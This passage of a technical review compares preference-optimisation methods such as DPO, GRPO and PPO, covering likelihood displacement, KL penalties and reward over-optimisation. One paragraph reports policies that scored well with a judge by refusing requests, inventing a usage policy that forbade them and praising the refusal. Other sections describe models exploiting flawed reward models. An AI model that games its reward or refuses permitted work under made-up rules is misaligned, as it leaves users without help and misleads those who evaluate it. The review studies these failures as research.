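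*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) uses this reversed penalty in Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO). MPO replaces DPO's loss with the probability of choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ when the policy must pick one of the two, and adds a term that keeps supervised fine-tuning data likely. It needs neither a reward model nor a reference policy in memory. Jiang, Huang and Wei fine-tuned Mistral-7B on mathematics problems and then trained it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences, which have little to do with mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO and 58.5% with IPO, but rose to 67.1% with MPO. On the harder MATH benchmark, it fell from 17.0% to 12.9% with DPO, 12.2% with IPO and 16.0% with MPO.

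MPO had an advantage in this comparison because its penalty kept it training on mathematics, while the other methods saw only preference data. That probably explains why it improved on the supervised model. The experiment shows that rehearsing old data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't test whether the penalty stops a policy from moving to bad new responses. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of penalty strength and the risk of overfitting the rehearsed data to future work.

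Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, help to show which part of training needs the penalty. Their method, PMPO, raises the log-probability of accepted responses, lowers that of rejected ones and adds β times the same reversed divergence. The accepted and rejected parts have separate weights, so each can run alone. In simulated control tasks, they varied β from 0 to 2:

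- with accepted responses only, β made little difference, and training worked without any penalty;
- with rejected responses only, training needed a β above 1 and could collapse quickly without a penalty;
- with both, it worked over a wider range but did best above 0.5.

Gemma-2B, trained on responses that a reward model had sorted into accepted and rejected, showed the same pattern. This happens because nothing limits how far training can lower the log-probabilities of rejected responses. The divergence contains the same log-probabilities with the opposite sign, so a large enough β stops them from falling further. But the penalty didn't prevent errors in the reward from affecting the model. The version trained on both kinds of feedback learned fastest, but partway through training it began to exploit the reward model, which worsened its results in GPT-4's comparisons.

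A different approach adds up the probabilities of the labelled responses. Whatever they don't use belongs to everything else, so no sampling is necessary. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of $y_w$ and $y_l$ and found that it declined gradually during DPO. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise such changes directly with

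$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

In the example, the pair starts with a combined probability of 0.8. P raises it to 0.909 and Q lowers it to 0.0101, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.016 for P and 19.1 for Q. Real responses are long and therefore have tiny probabilities, so Im and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities in both the penalty and the DPO loss. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with their method, N-DPO, compared with 21.7% with DPO. The model's average score on seven general benchmarks fell by 3.3 points with DPO and rose by 3.0 with N-DPO.

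Im and colleagues also compared N-DPO with DPO plus a supervised term on $y_w$. N-DPO had the higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate for all three models tested, but the supervised term preserved Mistral-7B's general abilities better. They also found that a few tokens accounted for much of the displacement. In Llama's DPO run, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, while the largest fall within a response was typically about 10. This may help explain how a model can write better answers even as the preferred responses become less likely as a whole.

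Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, derive a related remedy from the DPO loss. They split the loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that ignores them and penalises any difference between the implicit rewards of two responses. If the second part covered all responses, it would be zero only when the policy matched the reference. DPO computes it only for labelled pairs, so it doesn't penalise a shift that changes both implicit rewards in a pair equally. Pipano and colleagues, who made a similar diagnosis earlier, add that even such a narrow penalty can resist displacement if its minimum lies at or above the reference probability.

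Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, restores the missing part by grouping all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response" that holds the remaining probability. PRO treats this response as tied with each labelled one. In the three-response example, with half of the sampling weight on the hyper response and β = 1, the optimum is 0.61 for $y_w$, 0.21 for $y_l$ and 0.18 for $z$. At β = 0.1, the optimum for $y_w$ is 0.997. Both margins are finite even though the pair has only one label.

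Guo and colleagues varied β and the weight on the restored part separately. They trained Pythia-6.9B on responses marked good or bad after discarding 99% of the good ones. The model produced repetitive, meaningless text and won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't fix this, but raising the weight on the restored part did, and the win rate rose to 57.2%. In losses of this type, a larger β can't replace a penalty that covers the rest of the distribution.

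These offline penalties rely on an assumption about $z$. N-DPO is designed to keep its share of the probability unchanged, and PRO treats it as neither better nor worse than the labelled responses. Either is safer than letting the share drift, but both would work against raising it in the example by Song and colleagues, where the unlabelled response was the best of the three. PPO's reward model can give such a response a high score, but it may also overrate a bad one.

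*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* describes another method, A\*-PO, which solves the KL-regularised objective by regression in two stages and doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. It first estimates the threshold, which is the optimal value $\beta\log Z$, and then fits each response's implicit reward to its actual reward minus that value. This gives every scored response its own target probability, but it needs a numerical reward for each one, which preference pairs don't supply.

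### New samples need new labels

Only a new judgement of $z$ can correct its score. None of these penalties provides one, and neither does PPO's sampling, because PPO keeps using a reward model trained on the old comparisons. If that model overrates $z$, the policy receives the same wrong score every time it produces $z$.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of on-policy DPO in which each round samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains fresh preference labels and runs DPO on them. If a batch is large enough, the updated policy covers the target policy better than its predecessor did, so the next batch is more informative. To reach an error of ε, this method needs a number of labels proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas any method limited to pairs from the original policy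 needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, those factors are about 4.6 and 10,000.

The proof assumes that the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly and that the policy has a simple linear form, so the numbers don't transfer to real models. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, Kim and colleagues also found that on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

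The KL penalty is still useful when new labels are available, because it keeps the policy's samples varied enough to compare. To correct the score of $z$ in the example, labellers need to see $z$ next to $y_w$. That comparison appears in 16% of pairs drawn from the reference policy and 37% of pairs drawn from the optimum for the wrong reward model at β = 1. When β = 0.1, it appears in only about 0.02% of pairs from that optimum, because the policy almost always produces $z$, and labellers would almost always be comparing $z$ with itself.

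## Do PPO and its relatives also lower the probability of good responses during training?

PPO trains on responses the policy has just generated, so it has no fixed preferred response $y_w$ whose probability could fall. The corresponding failure is that a high-reward response becomes less likely while the average reward rises. This can happen even when the reward is perfect and no two responses share weights.

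### The exact update with three responses

Suppose again that each response has its own logit, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, which PPO and GRPO estimate from samples. The gradient for a response's logit is $\pi(y)A(y)$, where the advantage $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. After a small step with learning rate η,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y) \approx \eta\Big(\pi(y)A(y) - \sum_{y'}\pi(y')^2A(y')\Big).$$

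The first term is the change in the response's own logit. The sum is the same for every response and keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

Suppose a policy gives one correct response a probability of 0.1, another correct response 0.6 and a wrong response 0.3. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantage is 0.3 for each correct response and −0.7 for the wrong one. The table shows the change in each log-probability per unit of learning rate, and separates the effect of rewarding the correct responses from the effect of penalising the wrong one.

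| | Rare correct | Common correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding correct responses | −0.081 | +0.069 | −0.111 |
| Penalising the wrong response | +0.063 | +0.063 | −0.147 |
| Full update | −0.018 | +0.132 | −0.258 |

The rare correct response becomes less likely, although its advantage is the same as the common one's. The policy produces the common response six times as often, so that response's logit rises six times as fast. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in this example makes the step about 2.2 times as large without changing its direction.

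Here, the drop in probability comes entirely from rewarding the correct responses. The negative gradient, which pushes the wrong response down, raises both correct ones equally. *CoRPO* (2025) describes earlier experiments that fit this pattern. Training that only penalised wrong answers improved results regardless of the number of attempts, while training that only reinforced correct answers made the outputs less diverse.

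The optimum of the KL-regularised objective raises the probabilities of both correct responses by the same factor, 1.23 at β = 1 and 1.43 at β = 0.1. But the KL penalty can't prevent this fall at the first step, because training starts with the policy equal to the reference. The KL divergence is at its minimum there and has zero gradient, so the first step is the same at any β.

The penalty makes a difference later in training. Without it, if training continues in very small steps, the rare response's probability falls to 2.9% by the time the policy is right 99% of the time, and approaches zero in the limit. With the penalty, the update reaches zero only at the optimum, so the rare response's probability eventually recovers and ends above its starting point. The recovery can be slow because the penalty's effect on a response's logit is also proportional to that response's probability, which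 makes it weak for responses that have almost disappeared.

In this model, the other correct response gains more probability than the first one loses. A small step along the exact gradient can't lower the average reward, so the total probability of a correct answer rises. DPO doesn't guarantee this, because its loss can fall while probability moves to bad responses outside the pair. The guarantee requires exact gradients, small steps and a correct reward. It also covers only the average over all prompts, so an update can still make correct answers less likely on one prompt while improving others.

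### How sampling and clipping limit the negative gradient

In DPO, the weight on the negative gradient depends only on the margin. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 10 still has 54% of its initial weight, although $y_l$ has become about 22,000 times less likely relative to $y_w$. In on-policy training, the average push on a bad response is proportional to its current probability, because the response is pushed down only when the policy samples it. If that probability falls by a factor of 22,000, so does the average push. This should also weaken the squeezing effect, which is worst when training pushes down responses that are already unlikely.

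Clipping adds a second limit, which DPO lacks. At the usual setting of 0.2, it ends the direct push on a bad token once the token's log-probability has fallen by 0.22. But a 100-token response can still lose 22 units of log-probability per batch before every token reaches the limit, and clipping doesn't undo any harm the push has already done to good responses through shared weights.

The methods also differ in what happens after a good response becomes less likely. Pipano and colleagues tracked individual preferred responses through four epochs of DPO. Of those that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in every later epoch. With their method SquaredPO, which strengthens the regularisation on a response as its probability falls, the figure was 4.21%. PPO's KL penalty works in a similar direction because it adds reward for sampled tokens that are less likely under the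 policy than under the reference, but this only helps if the policy still produces the response.

### Rare correct proofs almost never gain

The clearest measurement over a whole training run comes from formal mathematics, where a proof checker supplies a reward with no errors to exploit. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each and a KL coefficient of 0.02. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the attempts at each theorem by original probability and compared the probability of every correct proof before and after training. Training usually raised the probability of high-ranked correct proofs but almost never raised that of the lowest-ranked ones.

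As a result, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original when given hundreds of attempts at each, although it solved more when given up to about 16. The chance of at least one success in many attempts can fall only if the total probability of a correct proof has fallen for some theorems. On those theorems, training moved probability from correct proofs to failed ones, even though the model improved on average.

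The GRPO objective gives the same credit for raising the probability of a rare proof by 10% as for raising that of a common one by 10%, so He and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimiser. The three-response example suggests another cause, that common responses receive more updates. Long proofs hardly ever repeat word for word, so each response in the example must stand for a group of similar proofs, in which raising the probability of one proof also raises the probability of the others through shared weights.

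Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give some evidence for such groups. They took pairs of correct solutions written by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and computed the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities, the same overlap that governs displacement in DPO. The overlap was much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, for which it was weak or negative. When the overlap is negative, rewarding a solution that uses one correct method directly lowers the probability of a solution that uses another.

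In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found the same concentration in ordinary mathematics problems. After GRPO, most of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were ones to which the original model had already assigned high probability. To correct this, they divide each response's weight by the number of times it is expected to appear in the group. In the three-response example, this would cancel the factor $\pi(y)$ and raise both correct responses equally. For real text, they instead use the average probability per token, which varies much less between responses, so the correction is milder. They also reduce the weight of tokens whose probability is already close to one.

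The table shows how often at least one of 64 attempts was correct, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Original | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 46.2% | 57.5% |

The Llama result is the most serious, because correct answers to some problems became so unlikely that the model no longer produced any in 64 attempts.

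He et al. tried two other remedies. One reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if the proof was already among the most likely in its group. The other takes two or three passes over each batch instead of one. The likely proofs then reach the clipping limit first, and later steps act mainly on the rare ones, so clipping helps rare responses in this case. With both remedies, the model solved 8,065 training theorems, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO and 7,707 for the model without training. These runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.10, so the gain can't be attributed to either remedy alone.

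### Wrong answers that are nearly right

The negative gradient can also do harm when responses share weights. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong responses. For each question, they reset the model, applied a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses.

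For many questions, the likelihood of correct responses rose very little, and for a significant share of the questions given to DeepSeek-1.5B, it fell. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. The term is broader than likelihood displacement as defined for DPO because it includes small gains, so its frequency doesn't measure how often correct responses became less likely.

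When the updates were repeated with all negative advantages set to zero to isolate the cause, the probability of the correct responses usually rose far more, several times as much for many of the worst-affected questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, it rose less for some responses than under full GRPO. Negative gradients can therefore help or hurt, depending on the question.

In full training runs, removing negative gradients made the model slightly worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% over five benchmarks with GRPO and 39.8% with positive updates only. About half of that difference comes from a single problem on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that negative gradients improve accuracy. It is better evidence that a larger rise in the probability of sampled correct responses doesn't guarantee a better model.

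The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were almost right. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong response listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalised the correct steps along with the mistake.

Deng and colleagues derive a condition much like the CHES score for DPO. A correct response gains less probability when its hidden embeddings resemble those of wrong responses and the model makes similar prediction errors in both. Resemblance to other correct responses has the opposite effect. They used this condition to score questions, then compared the ten questions with the highest scores to the ten with the smallest measured gains. The two lists shared five questions for DeepSeek-1.5B and six for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,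 compared with about two expected by chance.

GRPO with correct-or-wrong rewards also resembles DPO in that it pushes correct responses up and wrong ones down with equal total weight. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. A single wrong response to an easy question therefore receives a strong negative gradient, even though the policy rarely produces such responses.

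### Choosing which tokens to penalise

Deng and colleagues propose a remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), that applies the same calculation to individual tokens. It finds the tokens in wrong responses whose penalty would most reduce the probability of the correct responses, and weakens that penalty. In the primes example, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the one-update test, NTHR increased the gain in the correct responses' probability on every question, while weakening the penalty on the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

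Average accuracy over the five benchmarks also improved, from 41.1% to 41.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. Weakening the penalty on all tokens in wrong responses reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average to 40.0%, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. These differences are small too, and one or two problems on these benchmarks can move the average.

A follow-up, *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), extends the calculation to tokens in correct responses. A token's hidden reward estimates how much training on that token raises the probability of the group's correct responses. Most tokens had values near zero, and training only on the influential ones matched ordinary GRPO. Correct and wrong responses each contained some tokens with positive values and some with negative values.

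The follow-up then tested whether a bigger rise is always better. Giving more weight to tokens with negative values limits how much the sampled correct responses rise in probability, which leaves more probability for others. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this increased the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts from 72.5% to 76.7%, averaged over three competition benchmarks. Giving more weight to tokens with positive values helped most with the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model's most likely answer, which rose from 42.7% to 46.8% on six benchmarks. For the smaller model, both changes improved that accuracy by about the same amount. So a small rise for one correct response can be useful if it leaves more probability for other correct responses.

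### Collapse when models use a search engine

Displacement is more damaging in models that call tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied Search-R1, a method that trains a model to query a search engine while answering questions. GRPO runs of this kind often end in a sudden loss of all reward. The probability of correct responses went through three phases:

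1. At first it stayed almost constant, although the reward was rising.
2. From about step 60 to step 120 it fell slowly, while the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable.
3. After about step 120 it fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed.

A falling average likelihood across newly sampled responses is ambiguous, because a policy that writes more varied text gives each response a lower probability. Deng and colleagues therefore also ran one-update tests at several points in training, comparing the probabilities of the same responses before and after the update. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, correct responses that the policy had just produced became less likely on more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140, which is likelihood displacement in the strict sense.

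They give two reasons why tool use makes it worse. First, many wrong responses begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Second, search results are unlike the model's own text, and after reading them the model gives a lower probability to the words it writes next. Wrong responses with low probability have large prediction errors, which strengthen their negative gradients. Those gradients lower the probability of similar correct responses, and the next round starts from a less confident model. Response length and the number of searches hardly changed before the collapse, so they don't explain it.

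Penalising the same good search in a wrong response can't be the whole explanation, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If every correct response and 60% of the wrong ones opened with exactly the same search query, the net update would still raise the probability of that query's tokens. The harm must come from similar but not identical tokens, such as those in a differently worded query that retrieves the same documents.

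The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good response less likely than it was under the previous policy. The penalty applies only to responses with a non-negative advantage, only when the total log-probability of an action (such as a search query) has fallen, and only to the tokens whose log-probability fell. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO collapsed at about step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps.

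The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets. The GRPO figures come from the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 30.3% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 32.5% | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 43.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 38.5% | 39.6% | 48.3% |

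A variant that puts less of the penalty on the final answer, to encourage more searching, raised the 3B base model to 44.0%. The improvement is strong evidence that protecting the probability of good responses stabilises training, but weaker evidence that displacement started the collapse, because a penalty that slows harmful updates could also stop an instability with another cause.

### Why might PPO be more stable than GRPO?

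Citing the original Search-R1 experiments, Deng and colleagues note that PPO stays comparatively stable in the same kind of training. They point out that earlier explanations of the collapse don't account for this. Their own explanation doesn't fully account for it either, because they didn't measure the probability of correct responses under PPO.

The most obvious difference between PPO and GRPO is PPO's value model. Suppose good and bad searches are equally common, and the model answers correctly 50% of the time after a good search and 10% of the time after a bad one. Its overall success rate is 30%. If a good search leads to a wrong answer, GRPO gives every token in the response an advantage of −0.65. An accurate value model predicts 0.3 before the search and 0.5 after it. If PPO computes the advantage as the final reward minus the prediction, the search gets −0.3 and the answer gets −0.5.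 If it instead uses the change in prediction at each step, the search gets +0.2 and the answer still gets −0.5.

A value model can protect good steps in failed responses, but how well depends on its accuracy and on how PPO calculates advantages. GRPO's instability may also come partly from dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of five with one failure, that failure has an advantage of −2, compared with −0.8 before the division. As the model improves, such groups become more common, and their wrong responses receive unusually strong negative gradients.

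PPO may also just learn more slowly and reach the dangerous phase later. GRPO's fast convergence is one reason developers choose it for this task. PPO's stability did not consistently give it better scores. GRPO's best checkpoint was about one point ahead for three of the four models, and PPO was eight points ahead for the fourth. An experiment could help separate these explanations by adding a value model to GRPO, or removing the division, while tracking the same correct responses.

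### Is displacement only an offline problem?

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) attribute likelihood displacement to the limits of offline data. Elsewhere in the survey, they attribute it to the asymmetry in DPO's gradient that Yan and colleagues also described. That second argument has the problem explained earlier.

Offline data make displacement worse in some settings, including the small-network experiments by Yan and colleagues, but displacement can also occur when the model generates its own training data. GRPO samples from a very recent version of the policy, yet it failed to reinforce rare correct proofs and lowered the probability of correct search-based answers. In the refusal experiment described earlier, DPO caused severe displacement on pairs that the model had written itself.

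PPO and its relatives sample from the policy during training, so if wrong answers become common, they get sampled and a correct reward lowers their probability again. In DPO, an unlabelled bad response can keep gaining probability because the loss doesn't score it. Displacement in on-policy training therefore tends to favour common correct answers over rare ones, and it becomes catastrophic mainly when updates are unstable or the reward is wrong.

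Almost all of this evidence concerns GRPO. None of the language-model experiments above tracks a fixed set of preferred responses through a PPO run with a reward model trained on human preferences. The closest result is Song and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, in which on-policy RL lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses while raising that of a better response. The three-response calculation applies to PPO as well as GRPO, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real model.

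The effect of the KL penalty is just as uncertain. Both studies by Deng and colleagues leave the penalty and clipping out of their theory. This hardly matters in the one-update mathematics test, since neither affects the first gradient step from the original model. The full training runs used clipping at 0.2 and a KL penalty with a very small coefficient, 0.0001 for mathematics and 0.001 for search. At 0.001, a response whose log-probability has fallen by 100 gets a credit of only 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The collapse of these runs is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger penalty would do.

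He et al. found that raising the KL coefficient β from 0.02 to 0.10 helped stop the decline in success over many attempts, but success over many attempts improved little without their other changes. Huang, Xu and Li found that GRPO with a KL penalty eventually collapsed too, as did four other versions of the training method. They also proved that a fixed penalty can't always keep several solution methods in use, because the optimum concentrates on the best one when its reward advantage is large compared with β. If one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the optimum multiplies the odds in favour of the better method by about 150 at β = 0.02, but by only 2.7 at β = 0.1.

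## How does quality change as β is raised or lowered?

Plotting quality against β requires new judgements for every checkpoint of every run, which is expensive if people supply them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the founding study of over-optimisation, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

### Gold and proxy rewards under PPO

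This "gold" model had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then used PPO to train a policy against a proxy. The gold model also scored the policy's responses during training, but its scores weren't used to train the policy. Its labels contained no noise, so a gap between the two scores reflects what the proxy failed to learn.

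The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b\,d^*$. The gold score is back at its starting level at $e$ times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL. The formula is a fit with no derivation behind it, and it can't hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

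One value of $a$ fitted every size of proxy, while $b$ changed smoothly with size. Larger proxies reached better gold scores, so by the formula they had a smaller $b$ and a later peak. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training a proxy four times on the same comparisons didn't change it. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, they would slow the gold score's rise but could not make it fall. The errors must therefore be of another kind, perhaps with heavier tails.

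### A penalty that acts like early stopping

All those runs had β = 0. Gao and colleagues then varied β, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance, the gold score was the same for every β. A larger β made the gold score level off at a shorter distance, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened.

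If every run follows the same path, the objective stops improving where another unit of KL adds exactly β units of proxy reward. In these experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If the score equals $c\,d$, the run stops at $d = c/(2\beta)$, so halving β quadruples the KL. The table uses invented constants, $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 1$.

| β | KL where the run settles | Proxy score | Gold score |
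|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 5 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 20 | −1.97 |

The best β in this example is just under 0.1. Doubling it reduces the gain in quality by about 15% and halving it reduces the gain by about 39%, so a penalty that is too weak does more harm here than one that is too strong. The bottom row has the highest proxy score, so a developer who saw only that score would choose it.

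Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also point out that clipping still slows the policy's movement when β = 0. *KLip-PPO* (2026) proves that, for each sample, clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength depends on that sample's probability ratio and advantage. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained using PPO without a reference policy drifted steadily from its starting point and eventually over-optimised, even with clipping ranges as small as 0.0001.

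### Later sweeps with a learned reward

Later PPO experiments, most of them small, support the general picture. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a 124-million-parameter model to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. With a learned reward model, a strong penalty kept the policy from learning, and with a weak one its accuracy fell. At β = 0, accuracy improved for 2,500 steps and then dropped below its starting level. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) chose β values of 0.02 and 0.03 after a minimal search, because the gold reward showed some improvement there. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, well-tuned runs with a KL penalty moved quickly at first and then slowly, but the outcome was sensitive to β, and lowering it led to over-optimisation.

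*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied β for PPO and for a second algorithm that learns the value of each token. The two algorithms' curves of reward-model score against final KL were almost indistinguishable. This suggests that the score reached at a given KL depends more on the objective than on the algorithm. The curves don't show where true quality peaks, because the reward-model score is only a proxy for it.

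Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) most directly confirm Gao and colleagues' result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, although they used GRPO instead of PPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. Every run showed similar over-optimisation.

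Gold scores can keep rising while the answers become useless. In the same study, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring kept earning high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then praising the refusal.

### Evidence that the penalty does more than stop training

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and the final judgements. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

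| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, best β | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

If the penalty acted only as early stopping, the second and third rows would match. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the third row reports the best of several values of β and the second row doesn't. But the difference appears at all three sizes and reaches nearly nine points at the largest. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding, because a penalty can improve the best checkpoint without preventing the eventual decline.

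The method in the last row replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models tend to be more accurate in such regions, since very sharp peaks in the reward are often errors.

Reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, showed the same effect. In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. The optimum of the first round is $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and that of the second is $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, which is also the optimum of a single run at β/2. Yet in summarisation with Pythia 1B, no constant β matched the gold scores from resets. The win rate was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with the best constant β. With Qwen2.5-1.5B,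 the two were about equal, at 82.0% and 82.5%.

So the gold score need not depend on KL alone. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also supports this. With a KL penalty, at several values of β, the gold score rose consistently only close to the starting policy. A method that instead kept the policy among responses like those in the reward model's training data avoided over-optimisation at larger distances. The KL penalty penalises a given distance equally in every direction, including those in which the reward model is reliable.

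### When the reward is correct

There is less reason to use a KL penalty when the reward has few errors to exploit. In the number puzzle, PPO with the true reward kept improving at β = 0. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K math problems, using either an exact check of the answer or a fallible model judge as the reward. With the exact check, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one, while the penalty made almost no difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model (72.9% without it, 72.4% with it). With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one.

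*AGPO* (2026) measured the effect of very small penalties in a method related to GRPO that learns mainly from wrong answers. Raising β from 0 to 0.001 lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all five mathematics benchmarks, for example from 77.2% to 76.3% on MATH and from 30.1% to 28.5% on AIME 2024. The chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts hardly changed. However, performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps, so training for too long can do harm even when the reward is correct.

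### The same hump in DPO

DPO has no separate proxy reward model to compare with a gold model, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the model's summaries with human-written ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. The SLiC loss gives no gradient for a pair once $\beta m$ reaches 1.

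For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. After one epoch, runs with a smaller β had a larger KL, as the theory predicts. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs with small β did best after 25% of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept growing. Evaluating only the final model after the usual single epoch would therefore miss the best version.

IPO ended at lower KLs than the other two losses and over-optimised less. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no decline in quality. The version tested has a target margin of 1/β, twice the usual $1/(2\beta)$, so a smaller target doesn't explain these results. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KLs at the same β and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

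The curve from the PPO study also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL grows. They don't establish the curve's logarithmic form.

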